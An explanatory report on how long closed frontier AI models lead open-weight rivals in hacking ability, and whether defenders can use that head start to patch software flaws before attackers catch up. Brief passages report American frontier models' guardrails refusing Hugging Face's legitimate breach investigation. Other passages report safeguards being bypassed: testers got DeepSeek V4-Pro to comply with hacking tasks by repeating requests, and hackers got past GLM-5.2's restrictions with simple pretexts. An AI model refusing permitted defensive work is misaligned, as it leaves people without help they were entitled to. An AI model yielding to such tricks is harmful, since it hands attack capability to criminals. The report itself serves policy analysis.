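# AI lead times between leading developers and between the United States and China, and whether a few months can be used for defence

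## What a lead is, and what defenders must do before it ends

In artificial intelligence, a lead is the time between one model first reaching a level of capability and a rival model matching it. Since 2023, American companies have built every model at the frontier, meaning the highest capability any model has shown at a given date. Chinese models have followed an average of seven months behind, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Anyone can download several of the closest followers.

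The length of this lead became a practical matter for computer security in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan to give the model to selected companies and software maintainers, but not the public, so that they could repair important programs before similar models spread. Whether such a plan works depends on how long the lead lasts and how long the repairs take.

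### Closed and open-weight models

A modern AI model consists largely of parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through its own service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model.

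This difference determines who can stop misuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for hacking ability. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists what the developer of a closed model can do: detect and disrupt misuse, strengthen safeguards when someone finds a weakness, refuse particular users, or withdraw the model. The developer does all of this through the service it runs, so a developer cannot do the same for copies of an open-weight model running on private machines.

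The remaining safeguard is to train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can often undo that training easily. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers got it to comply just by repeating the request a few times. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well the model resists manipulative prompts.

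Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.ai conceded in August 2026, while preparing to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model. The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, has since shown about 410,000 downloads in one month, and removing the page would not remove those copies. Hardware limits who can run the model, which has 753 billion parameters. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum at 217 GB, which is too much for an ordinary laptop but within reach of a company or criminal group that can rent servers.

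Defenders also benefit from open weights. According to Axios, Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, to investigate a breach after the guardrails on American frontier models blocked the work.

### Counting a lead in months

For each leading open model, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker, finds the earliest closed model with the same score and counts the months between them. For example, if the first closed model to score 50 on a test did so in January and the first open-weight model did so in June, the open model would lag by five months.

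A model's lag is different from the gap in scores on a given day. Suppose that by June the developer of A has released model C, which scores 60. B then trails the frontier by ten points. If C had scored only 52, B would trail by two points, but its lag behind A would still be five months. Epoch AI publishes both figures. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months and trailed by 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The gap in points measures how much better the defenders' tools are at a given moment, while the lag measures how long defenders had a given tool before others could download its equal. Defenders have to make repairs within that lag.

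A lag can be measured only after a follower catches up, so nobody can say how long A's lead will last until one scores 50. AISI put the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, but warned that this figure did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump Mythos Preview had made.

The measured length of a lead also depends on the dates chosen. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it published the weights. Counting from one announcement to the other leaves out both periods, so it understates the partners' head start.

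The length of a lead also depends on which skill is measured. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 slightly outscores Anthropic's Fable 5 at finding known flaws (84.5 to 83.8 on the CyberGym test) but is far behind it at building attacks from them (54.4 to 78.0 on ExploitBench). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) therefore measures a lead against one stated capability, and the lead over a particular attacker ends when that attacker can first use an adequate substitute for it. A model may be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion.

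### From a flaw to a protected machine

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is the working code or procedure that uses it. Vulnerabilities can survive for decades. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical equipment. An attacker could use it to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to that machine. A flaw is a zero-day while the software's maker does not know about it. Once the maker knows, or has issued a fix that some users lack, it is an N-day, where N is the number of days since the flaw became known.

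Repairing such a flaw takes six stages. First, a person or a model notices something wrong while reading the program's code or attacking a test copy. The finder then confirms the flaw by reproducing it and checking that an attacker could reach it, because many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless. Next, the finder reports it privately to the maintainer, the person or company responsible for the program. The maintainer writes a fix and tests that it breaks nothing else, then releases a new version that contains it. Finally, the new version is installed on every machine that runs the program. A machine without the new version is as open to attack as it was before anyone found the flaw.

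The middle of this sequence follows a custom called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells only the maintainer, and publishes the details after a fix exists or an agreed deadline passes. Anthropic followed this custom with the flaws that Mythos Preview found. For each flaw still awaiting a fix, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the flaw's description. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but Anthropic can use it later to prove that it had the description when it published the hash.

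Public records contain little information about how long the stages take. The Vulnerability Timeline and Exposure Metrics, a framework from 2015, lists nine dates in the life of a flaw, from its introduction into the code to the installation of the fix. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) searched open databases for most of these dates for 3,758 vulnerabilities recorded as exploited. They found a public disclosure date for 98%, evidence of a fix for 15.7%, and the date of the private report for none.

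The median time from discovery to fix was 11.4 days for the 332 flaws where it could be computed. This probably understates the full repair time. Nearly all the discovery dates record when Red Hat, a distributor of Linux software, learned of the flaw, and the finder may have known for much longer. The figure also excludes the time taken to install the fix, because each organisation has its own installation date and these dates are not public.

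### The timing condition

A lead protects the users of a program only if all six stages, counted from the day the defenders receive the model, take less time than the lag plus the time that an attacker with a comparable model then needs to find and exploit the same flaw:

repair time < lag + attacker's time

The numbers in this example are invented. The lag is 150 days, and attackers need another 30 days once they have a comparable model, so defenders have 180 days. One team maintains a web browser that updates itself, and another maintains a factory control device whose owners install new software only during a rare shutdown of the production line.

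| Stage (invented figures, in days) | Browser | Factory device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | 30 | 30 |
| Confirmation | 5 | 10 |
| Private report | 2 | 5 |
| Fix | 20 | 65 |
| Release | 14 | 30 |
| Installation | 10 | 400 |
| Total | 81 | 540 |

The browser team finishes with 99 days to spare. The factory device misses the limit by 360 days, and would still miss it if the lag doubled to 300 days. It would also miss it if a model found the flaw on the first day, because discovery takes only 30 of the 540 days. For equipment like this, a lead helps only if someone shortens the installation stage or protects the device in another way, such as by taking it off the network.

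Real durations vary, and Commey states a stricter condition in terms of probability. Selected defenders must finish deploying their protection before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the developer itself releases the model to the public. There is no allowance for the time an attacker needs after obtaining the substitute. Commey assumes that each waiting time has a constant chance of ending at any moment. If defenders finish at an average rate μ, adversaries obtain a substitute at an average rate λ, and the developer releases the model after a time τ, the probability that the defenders come first is

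μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If the developer never releases the model, the second factor equals one, and the probability is the adversaries' average time divided by the sum of the two averages. With the invented figures above, the probability is 150 / (150 + 81), or about 65%, for the browser and 150 / (150 + 540), or about 22%, for the factory device. So a team that comfortably meets the simple condition on average can still lose about a third of the time. Commey assumes a constant chance because it keeps the mathematics tractable. This assumption exaggerates the spread for a well-organised repair process, but a team that is ahead on average can still lose whenever durations are uncertain.

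Both versions of the condition assume that the attacker does not already know the flaw, but sometimes the attacker does. The security researchers Bilge and Dumitraş, whose work Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them. A repair still ends such an attack, but it comes too late to prevent it.

The lag between published models can also overstate how long defenders have against a capable adversary. A state agency might steal a closed model's weights, buy access through an intermediary, or train its own model on the closed model's outputs (distillation). In Commey's model, the adversary's wait ends when the first of these routes succeeds.

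### The second clock

A fix gives attackers information. They can compare the old version of a program with the new one, see which lines changed, and work back to the flaw, which is usually much easier than searching the whole program for it. With open-source software they may not have to wait for the new version, because the maintainer's change is often visible in the public code before users receive it. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its reaching users, and it sets a second condition:

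patch gap < time an attacker needs to turn the fix into an exploit

Suppose the browser in the example is open-source and attackers need five days, again an invented figure, to turn a fix into an exploit. The fix becomes visible on day 57 and the last users install it on day 81, a patch gap of 24 days. Some users are open to attack for up to 19 of those days, even though the browser easily met the first condition. The factory device's maker releases its fix on day 140, and attackers have an exploit by day 145, five days before the lead ends and 395 days before the last factory installs the update.

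Open-weight models can already turn public software fixes into working exploits. In an experiment that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises, GLM-5.3 did this with Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces data in which the time from disclosure to exploitation had already fallen steeply before such models existed, mostly between 2018 and 2023. Those data cover only flaws that attackers went on to use, so they can't be generalised to the typical flaw.

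Finding more flaws therefore carries a risk as well as a benefit. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, points out that attackers without access to Mythos Preview could still see every vulnerability that the participating firms published. Many users install fixes slowly, so more disclosures could leave more machines with a known weakness. But each repair also removes a flaw that attackers might later have found. Whether defenders gain overall depends on how many of the flaws attackers would have found anyway and how quickly users update.

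### Main dates in 2026

The first downloadable model below came 143 days after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The second came from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, which promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had cut hacking data before releasing the weights.

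- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts it to eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations.
- **14 August:** Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back its weights.
- **28 August:** Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3.
- **Early November:** Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November.

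## The case that a few months is a usable head start

Supporters of restricted access think a lead of a few months is worth having, because defenders can use it to remove flaws that attackers would later find with a downloadable model. Some expect this to make certain important programs safer, while others go further and think defenders can gain an advantage that outlasts the lead.

### The argument in steps

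Dangerous abilities appear first in a few closed models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how often Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, until then Anthropic's best model, turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The only close rival that spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was also a closed model. It did almost as well as Mythos Preview at carrying out a complete attack in British government tests, according to *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

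The hacking ability will then spread. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and Carlini and colleagues at the company attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. So a rival that builds an equally good programming model will probably get much of the hacking skill too. Anthropic wrote in April that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

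Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws and repair them. Carlini and colleagues compare it to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as some people feared when the tools first came into wide use, but defenders now routinely use them to check important open-source software. Searching with a model is also cheap by the standards of professional security work. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

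The owner of a program can fix a flaw directly once it is found, whereas an attacker still has to build an exploit and reach a vulnerable machine. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that a single release of Firefox fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

If all of this is right, giving defenders the model first lets them fix flaws before attackers can search for those flaws with an equal tool. Anthropic said that "for cyber defenders to come out ahead, we need to act now." Giving defenders early access also compares well with the alternatives. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers would have started searching on the same day as defenders. If it had given the model to nobody, the flaws would have stayed in place until a follower's model exposed them.

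### What its supporters expect

Anthropic, which has the larger ambition, described Project Glasswing as a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders. On 5 May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Chinese models were six to twelve months behind and companies had about that long to fix the software flaws. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* quotes him as saying that the world could end up better off than before, because "there's only so many bugs to find".

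That window was already tight for one of Anthropic's own partners, the bank JPMorganChase. American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'* reported that the bank's head, Jamie Dimon, said at the same event that it could probably deal with the flaws in its own applications in "a year or so". GLM-5.3's weights came out less than four months after the two men spoke, although that model is much weaker at building exploits than at finding flaws.

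AISI makes a more limited claim. It calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards. It concludes that defenders have "a short window to prepare", and repeats official British advice to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defences. It does not predict which side will end up ahead.

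The policy researcher Helen Toner had described the idea more generally in 2025. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues against plans to keep dangerous AI out of malicious hands indefinitely. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Keeping that ability scarce would therefore require controls over more and more people, with less and less effect. Toner proposes treating the time before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

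Toner's buffer is broader than a lead in two ways. It can begin before any model has the ability, as soon as researchers can clearly forecast it. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer, as does delaying an open release. The preparation also need not involve AI. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning for recovery after a large attack. Such measures could help the owners of the factory device in the earlier example, who cannot install a fix before the lead ends. She does not claim that the buffer will always be long enough, since someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

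In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) worry more that the head start will be wasted. In a 2025 report, they coined the term "differential access" for shaping who can use AI's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. One of their proposals was a small coalition of AI developers and major software suppliers, much like the one Anthropic formed a year later. They now argue that, besides restricting access, someone must decide which defenders need help first, turn the models into tools that a hospital or water utility can use, and send engineers to install them.

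They compare this with China's experience of Covid-19. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were less potent than Western ones and too few elderly people took them. When the restrictions ended, a devastating wave of deaths followed. If defenders do little with a lead in AI, the lead could hide a weakness in the same way.

Mozilla, which has done the repairs on its own product, is the most optimistic, writing that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." It argues that until now browser makers could not hope to find every flaw, so they tried to make attacks expensive. A determined attacker could still spend months of expert work finding one flaw that automated tools had missed. If a model can find everything that an expert can, that work no longer gives the attacker an advantage.

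### Why attackers may gain before defenders do

These proposals apply an older principle called differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2002. When people cannot prevent a dangerous technology, they can try to delay it and speed up the technologies that protect against it, so that the protection arrives first. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that limiting what AI models can do is not enough, and that society must also adapt to them. Bostrom's principle is harder to apply to hacking, because the same model can be used for both attack and defence. Developers therefore cannot build the defensive technology first, but they can give defenders access to the model before others get it.

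Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, examined what happens when both sides get better at finding flaws. In their model a program contains N flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, and each side's finds are a random selection. The attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. The expected number of zero-days is

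min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If attackers and defenders improve equally at finding flaws, the improvement helps attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 zero-days, because the two sides have mostly found different flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. Beyond that point the number falls, because the defender has also found most of the attacker's flaws. It is 16 when each side finds 80, and zero when each finds all 100.

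Garfinkel and Dafoe did not model a head start, but their formula can show what one would do. The figures below are invented.

| Situation, for a program with 100 flaws | Attacker finds | Defender finds | Expected zero-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides have old tools | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Both get a better model at once | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Only defenders have the better model | 10 | 40 | 6 |
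| Attackers catch up after defenders stop searching | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Attackers catch up while defenders keep searching | 40 | 80 | 8 |

Defenders who search once and stop are safer during the lead but lose the whole benefit when it ends. In this example, defenders must find about 78 of the 100 flaws before attackers catch up, or attackers will be better off than they were with the old tools.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that the two sides find unrelated flaws. If the attacker's model found the same 40 flaws as the defender's, the attacker would gain no zero-days. The head-start argument therefore works only if similar models find similar flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, which would make defensive searching nearly useless. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the best later study supported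 his claim about rediscovery, though not conclusively.

AI may have changed this. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws as each other more often than human researchers do, and that this would favour defenders. When Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview, they told each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file, partly to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times. This gives the suggestion some support, but only for copies of one model. A Chinese model with different training might find fewer of the same flaws.

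The formula also overstates how well defenders do, because it stops counting a flaw as soon as they find it and leaves out the time needed to repair it.

### Does a program run out of flaws?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders eventually win because the number of flaws is fixed. Amodei relies on the same premise, and Mozilla states it too: "The defects are finite." Mozilla argues this on the grounds that people design software like Firefox in separate parts so that they can understand it. It had not seen Mythos Preview find any flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it doubts that later models will uncover kinds of flaw beyond human understanding.

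The premise is trivially true for any one version of a program, since a finite amount of code can contain only so many mistakes. But defenders also need the flaws to be few enough to find, and they need programmers to add new ones more slowly than defenders remove them.

Suppose programmers add 10 flaws a month and defenders find and fix 5% of all existing flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at 200, because 5% of 200 is 10. If a better model lets defenders remove 20% a month, the number falls to 50. These figures are invented too, but they show why a better tool can make a program much safer without removing every flaw, and why the gain lasts only while defenders keep searching.

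AI could raise or lower the rate at which new software flaws appear. Amodei expects models like Mythos to write code that is more secure from the start, and Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to eventually catch flaws before new code ships. Mozilla warns that programs written largely by AI could grow beyond human understanding, and that their flaws could multiply at least as fast as the ability to find them.

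There is better evidence that, so far, one search has usually failed to find most of the existing flaws. Opus 4.6 helped Mozilla fix 22 security flaws in Firefox, and a search with Mythos Preview soon afterwards led to the 271 fixes. The second search used a better model and may also have been more thorough, but either way the first had left most of the findable flaws in place.

The program curl, which is widely used for transferring data over networks, has a similar history. The security company AISLE scanned it in autumn 2025 and reported 29 valid findings, including five recorded vulnerabilities. A later AISLE scan found six more vulnerabilities. One was over 25 years old, so it had been in the code during the first scan.

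In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), who created curl, proposed a way to tell whether a program is running out of flaws. If tools were finding nearly all of them, new reports should soon concern only recently written code. The average age of vulnerabilities at discovery should fall towards zero, and the number of bug fixes should drop. At the end of April 2026, neither had begun to fall. Stenberg stressed that this was weak evidence because it came from a single project. It was also early, and the average age will stay high while defenders work through a backlog of old flaws, even if they are close to the end of it.

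Vulnerabilities kept turning up in curl after Mythos Preview's first scan, which found only one low-severity problem, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*. In his weekly email of 12 June 2026, Stenberg listed eighteen vulnerabilities awaiting the next release and saw "no reason to expect any slowdown". In October, his *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced another release with fixes for twenty-two. Some of these vulnerabilities may have been in new code, but a nearly clean result from the best model available was clearly a poor guide to what other searches would find.

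### Safer software or a lasting advantage

A lead can still make some important software safer if defenders fix some flaws that attackers would otherwise have found and users install the fixes in time. This is most plausible for browsers and other widely used programs with well-staffed security teams and automatic updates. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) supports early access for the largest vendors because models work best on the common software that fills their training data. By the same reasoning, Mythos Preview is likely to help least with industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software.

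A lasting advantage would require much more of defenders, who would have to keep removing flaws faster than new code adds them and keep finding those that each better model exposes. Carlini and colleagues expect defence to win "eventually", but think attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. They also see no reason for hacking ability to level off at Mythos Preview. If they are right, later models will find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, so a single clean-up cannot secure a lasting advantage.

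Defenders might instead renew their head start with every new model, so that they always have a better one than attackers do. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but only alongside other preparations. Anthropic moved towards a standing arrangement of this kind in October 2026, when it expanded its programme that gives vetted security professionals its most capable models, including future ones, with fewer blocks on hacking work.

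## The objections: slow repair, weak secrecy and the cost to defenders

Critics of restricted access raise three objections. Some say flaws take too long to fix for a head start in finding them to matter much. Others doubt that the head start is large, because attackers can already do a lot with older models. Still others argue that keeping the best model from most defenders leaves those defenders worse protected. These objections are independent and sometimes conflict.

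### Repair is too slow

A model like Mythos Preview mainly speeds up the discovery of flaws, while people still have to confirm each one, write the fix and install it. The Internet Governance Project (2026) wrote in April that the bottleneck in security work was moving from discovery to repair. Anthropic made the same point in its May update on Project Glasswing, writing that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch what AI had found. By October the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

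The security newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that the backlog then compounds. In an invented example, a team that receives 10 valid reports a month and can fix 12 has no backlog. If a better model raises the reports to 100 a month, the backlog grows by 88 a month and reaches 528 after six months. A flaw reported then would wait 44 months for its turn.

Many of the people who fix software flaws are volunteers. A survey by the company Tidelift, cited by Resilient Cyber, found that 60% of open-source maintainers were unpaid and that 61% of those worked alone. *The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026) describes the work at Gentoo, a version of Linux. Someone has to decide whether a reported flaw matters given how people use the program, and whether a proposed fix is valid and breaks nothing else. Górny suspects that some hurried fixes are making things worse.

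Michael Catanzaro, a developer of the GNOME desktop, writes in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026) that most AI-written reports are now "pretty good", but that enough good reports can still overwhelm volunteers. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

Critics also consider the backlog of unrepaired flaws dangerous in itself. SecureWorld's *AppSec Didn't Need a Faster Way to Find Bugs* calls known but unpatched flaws "a new, higher category of risk". A list of them is worth stealing, and maintainers who spend time on minor flaws have less time for serious ones, so finding flaws can add risk even though they were already in the program.

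Other people may also find the same flaws. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 fixes among Anthropic's 37,966 findings in its November audit, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and warns that rediscovery becomes more likely the longer a finding goes unfixed. The argument for a head start works only if similar models find similar flaws. If they do, attackers will also find the flaws that defenders have found but not repaired.

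Supporters reply that the number of people protected matters more than the share of findings fixed. Anthropic's partners maintain some of the most widely used software, and the company says their repairs reduce the risk for billions of users. Public counts miss much of this work. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's public ledger covers only open-source projects, so it omits any flaws that Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

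Companies that own their code can work faster because they do not have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic reported that its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own programs in three weeks. Outsiders cannot check that figure or the partners' private repairs.

Catanzaro complains about the reports but still wants more scanning. He argues that attackers will certainly scan any project that its own developers do not, so slowing the reports would leave the flaws in place for someone else to find. Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, thinks attackers probably have the same trouble as defenders telling real flaws from false alarms.

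The supporters' reply is convincing for a product like Firefox, which one organisation writes, repairs and updates. It is weaker for the small open-source components inside such products, because a single volunteer may maintain code that runs on millions of machines. The number of users is also a poor measure of possible harm, since a flaw in power-grid software could do great damage even though only a few companies use that software.

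### There may be little lead to use

The security expert Bruce Schneier questioned Anthropic's account from the start. On 13 April, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he called the announcement "very much a PR play". He accepted that the new models could write effective exploits without human help, but pointed out that AISLE had reproduced the published findings with older, cheaper models.

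Four days later he and David Lie complained on the blog Schneier on Security that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". Anthropic had said how often human reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings, but not how often the model raised false alarms. If a model flags thousands of harmless pieces of code, skilled people still have to go through them.

Schneier became more critical over the next two months. In May, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), he noted that British testers had found the generally available GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview. He suggested that Anthropic was presenting a limit it could not avoid as a responsible choice, because Mythos Preview was very expensive to run and the company did not seem to have the resources for a general release. In June, he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the claim that the model was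 better at finding flaws was "just not true". He found something "fishy" in Anthropic's figures and objected that the company would not release the details behind them.

Anthropic had by then partly answered the question about false alarms. It reported in its May update that reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. But these were Anthropic's own figures, and Schneier wanted independent audits.

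Stanislav Fort of AISLE makes the technical case in more detail in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He separates security work into scanning a large program, spotting a flaw in a given piece of code, confirming it, fixing it and building an exploit. He argues that several of these tasks do not need a frontier model, and that results depend more on the surrounding software and expertise used to choose which code to examine and check the model's findings. With a good system of this kind, a team could run a cheap model over an entire program instead of relying on an expensive one to look in the right places.

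AISLE sells such a system, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but by April it had found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities across over 30 projects. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort adds that AISLE found three more in the operating system FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching there.

An older model could sometimes build the attack as well. On 26 March, before the Mythos announcement, FreeBSD published its fix for a flaw that Anthropic later showcased. According to the timeline in flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, three days later another group asked Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the flaw and had two working exploits after about four hours. FreeBSD had already described the flaw, so the model did not have to discover it.

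If attackers can do this much without the best model, secrecy protects less than it used to. Valsorda, who once led the security team of the programming language Go, argues that keeping a vulnerability report confidential now matters much less, because attackers can ask their own model to look for the flaw. A well-funded state may be further ahead still, since its agencies can combine available models with their own experts and tools, and they have no reason to announce what they can do. Public evidence cannot rule out that the lead over such a state is close to zero from the start.

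The main reply is that recognising a flaw is much easier than finding one. AISLE gave the small models the faulty piece of code with some context, and Fort says this did not test whether they could search a whole program. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, reports that none of five publicly available models reliably found the two flaws tested when given the whole files.

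False alarms explain much of the difference. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small blocks of code), and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. A model recognises all 10 but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions. It produces about 510 warnings, and only 2% of them are real. If it were tested on just the 10 faulty functions, the same model would get a perfect score. These numbers are invented, but real models also raise false alarms. After a reader's challenge, Fort's team showed its models the repaired FreeBSD code, and most of them still reported a flaw in it.

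Mythos Preview is much better than Opus 4.6 at building exploits, which helps defenders too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Semgrep's *Mythos* identifies this as the model's biggest advance. A model that can attack a test copy of the program can discard many of its own false alarms before a person sees them.

Fort answers that the surrounding system can do the sorting, and AISLE's confirmed findings show that a skilled team can make this work. The lead is therefore probably small against a well-equipped group that only needs to find flaws. It is larger against attackers who lack such a system or who need a complicated exploit. Schneier's June statement is hard to reject if it is applied only to finding flaws. In a later Semgrep comparison, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, a downloadable model did better than Mythos on one type of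 flaw. Schneier's statement would be wrong about exploits, where Mythos Preview led both of the academic tests that Anthropic cited in May.

Schneier's view of who benefits also changed. In April he thought defenders had an advantage for the time being, because an AI can find a flaw that needs fixing more easily than it can find and exploit one. In May he wrote that finding and exploiting flaws seemed easier than finding and fixing them. Both can be true if the April statement is about the model's work and the May statement includes the people who must write and install the fix.

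### Most defenders are left out

Schneier and Lie supported early access for the largest vendors, but argued that fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community. They worried most about specialised equipment such as medical devices. An attacker who knows the equipment could guide the model, while most of the engineers who know the equipment equally well and would defend it had no access to the model.

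They also objected to a private company deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. They proposed funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures, but did not ask Anthropic to release the model to everyone.

Z.ai went further when it announced GLM-5.3 in August, writing that an open world "cannot have only open attack surfaces" (the parts of a system that an attacker can reach) and "must also have an open shield." Attackers can study open-source code freely, so on this view defenders need tools that are just as freely available. Axios reported Z.ai's claim that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

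Open weights have several advantages over a closed service for defenders. A bank can search its private code without sending it to another company, and engineers can retrain the model for unusual equipment. Defenders also avoid the risk that a provider will refuse a legitimate request, as happened to Hugging Face while it was investigating a breach. A government cannot cut off access to a copy that a defender already holds. In June, Washington ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. That same week, Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, said that the path to human-level AI "must never be enclosed by high walls" (Invezz, 2026).

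Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, also thinks they help balance attack and defence. But by 30 October he was nervous about his prediction that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight in April, as he admitted in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

Opponents of open release answer that it gives attackers access on the same day as defenders, so defenders get no head start. An attacker then needs only one usable flaw that defenders have not taken through every stage of repair. Slow repair is therefore an argument against releasing everything at once, although critics also use it against Project Glasswing.

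Safeguards do little to change this. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai added protections against malicious requests to GLM-5.3. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers got past the restrictions on Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, with pretexts as simple as claiming to protect their own company. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot ban such users or take the model back.

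Z.ai also saw value in a head start, and gave selected security partners controlled access during the two weeks before it published the weights. But Anthropic found that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, so the delay would allow roughly enough time to write a fix, and none to find the flaw first or install the fix afterwards.

Developers can also scan code for defenders without giving out the model. Z.ai lets open-source maintainers have a GLM model check their code, and Anthropic began a similar service in October. This helps some defenders outside the chosen group without giving attackers the same access. It does not help a company that wants to keep its code private, and Anthropic's version leaves maintainers to sort the findings themselves.

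Critics who make this objection cannot easily also claim that the lead is small. Excluded defenders have lost a great deal only if Mythos Preview is much more useful than the older models and good tools that attackers already have, and in that case releasing it would be more dangerous.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to six factual questions:

- How long is the lag in hacking ability? A year might be enough for a large bank like JPMorganChase, but four months would not.
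- Why does the lag close? If followers depend on copying the leaders' models, developers and governments may be able to slow them down. If followers make the same advances independently, restricting access to one model will not delay them much.
- How many of the flaws that defenders find do they fix? Private repairs make this hard to count, and a few fixes in important programs may matter more than thousands elsewhere.
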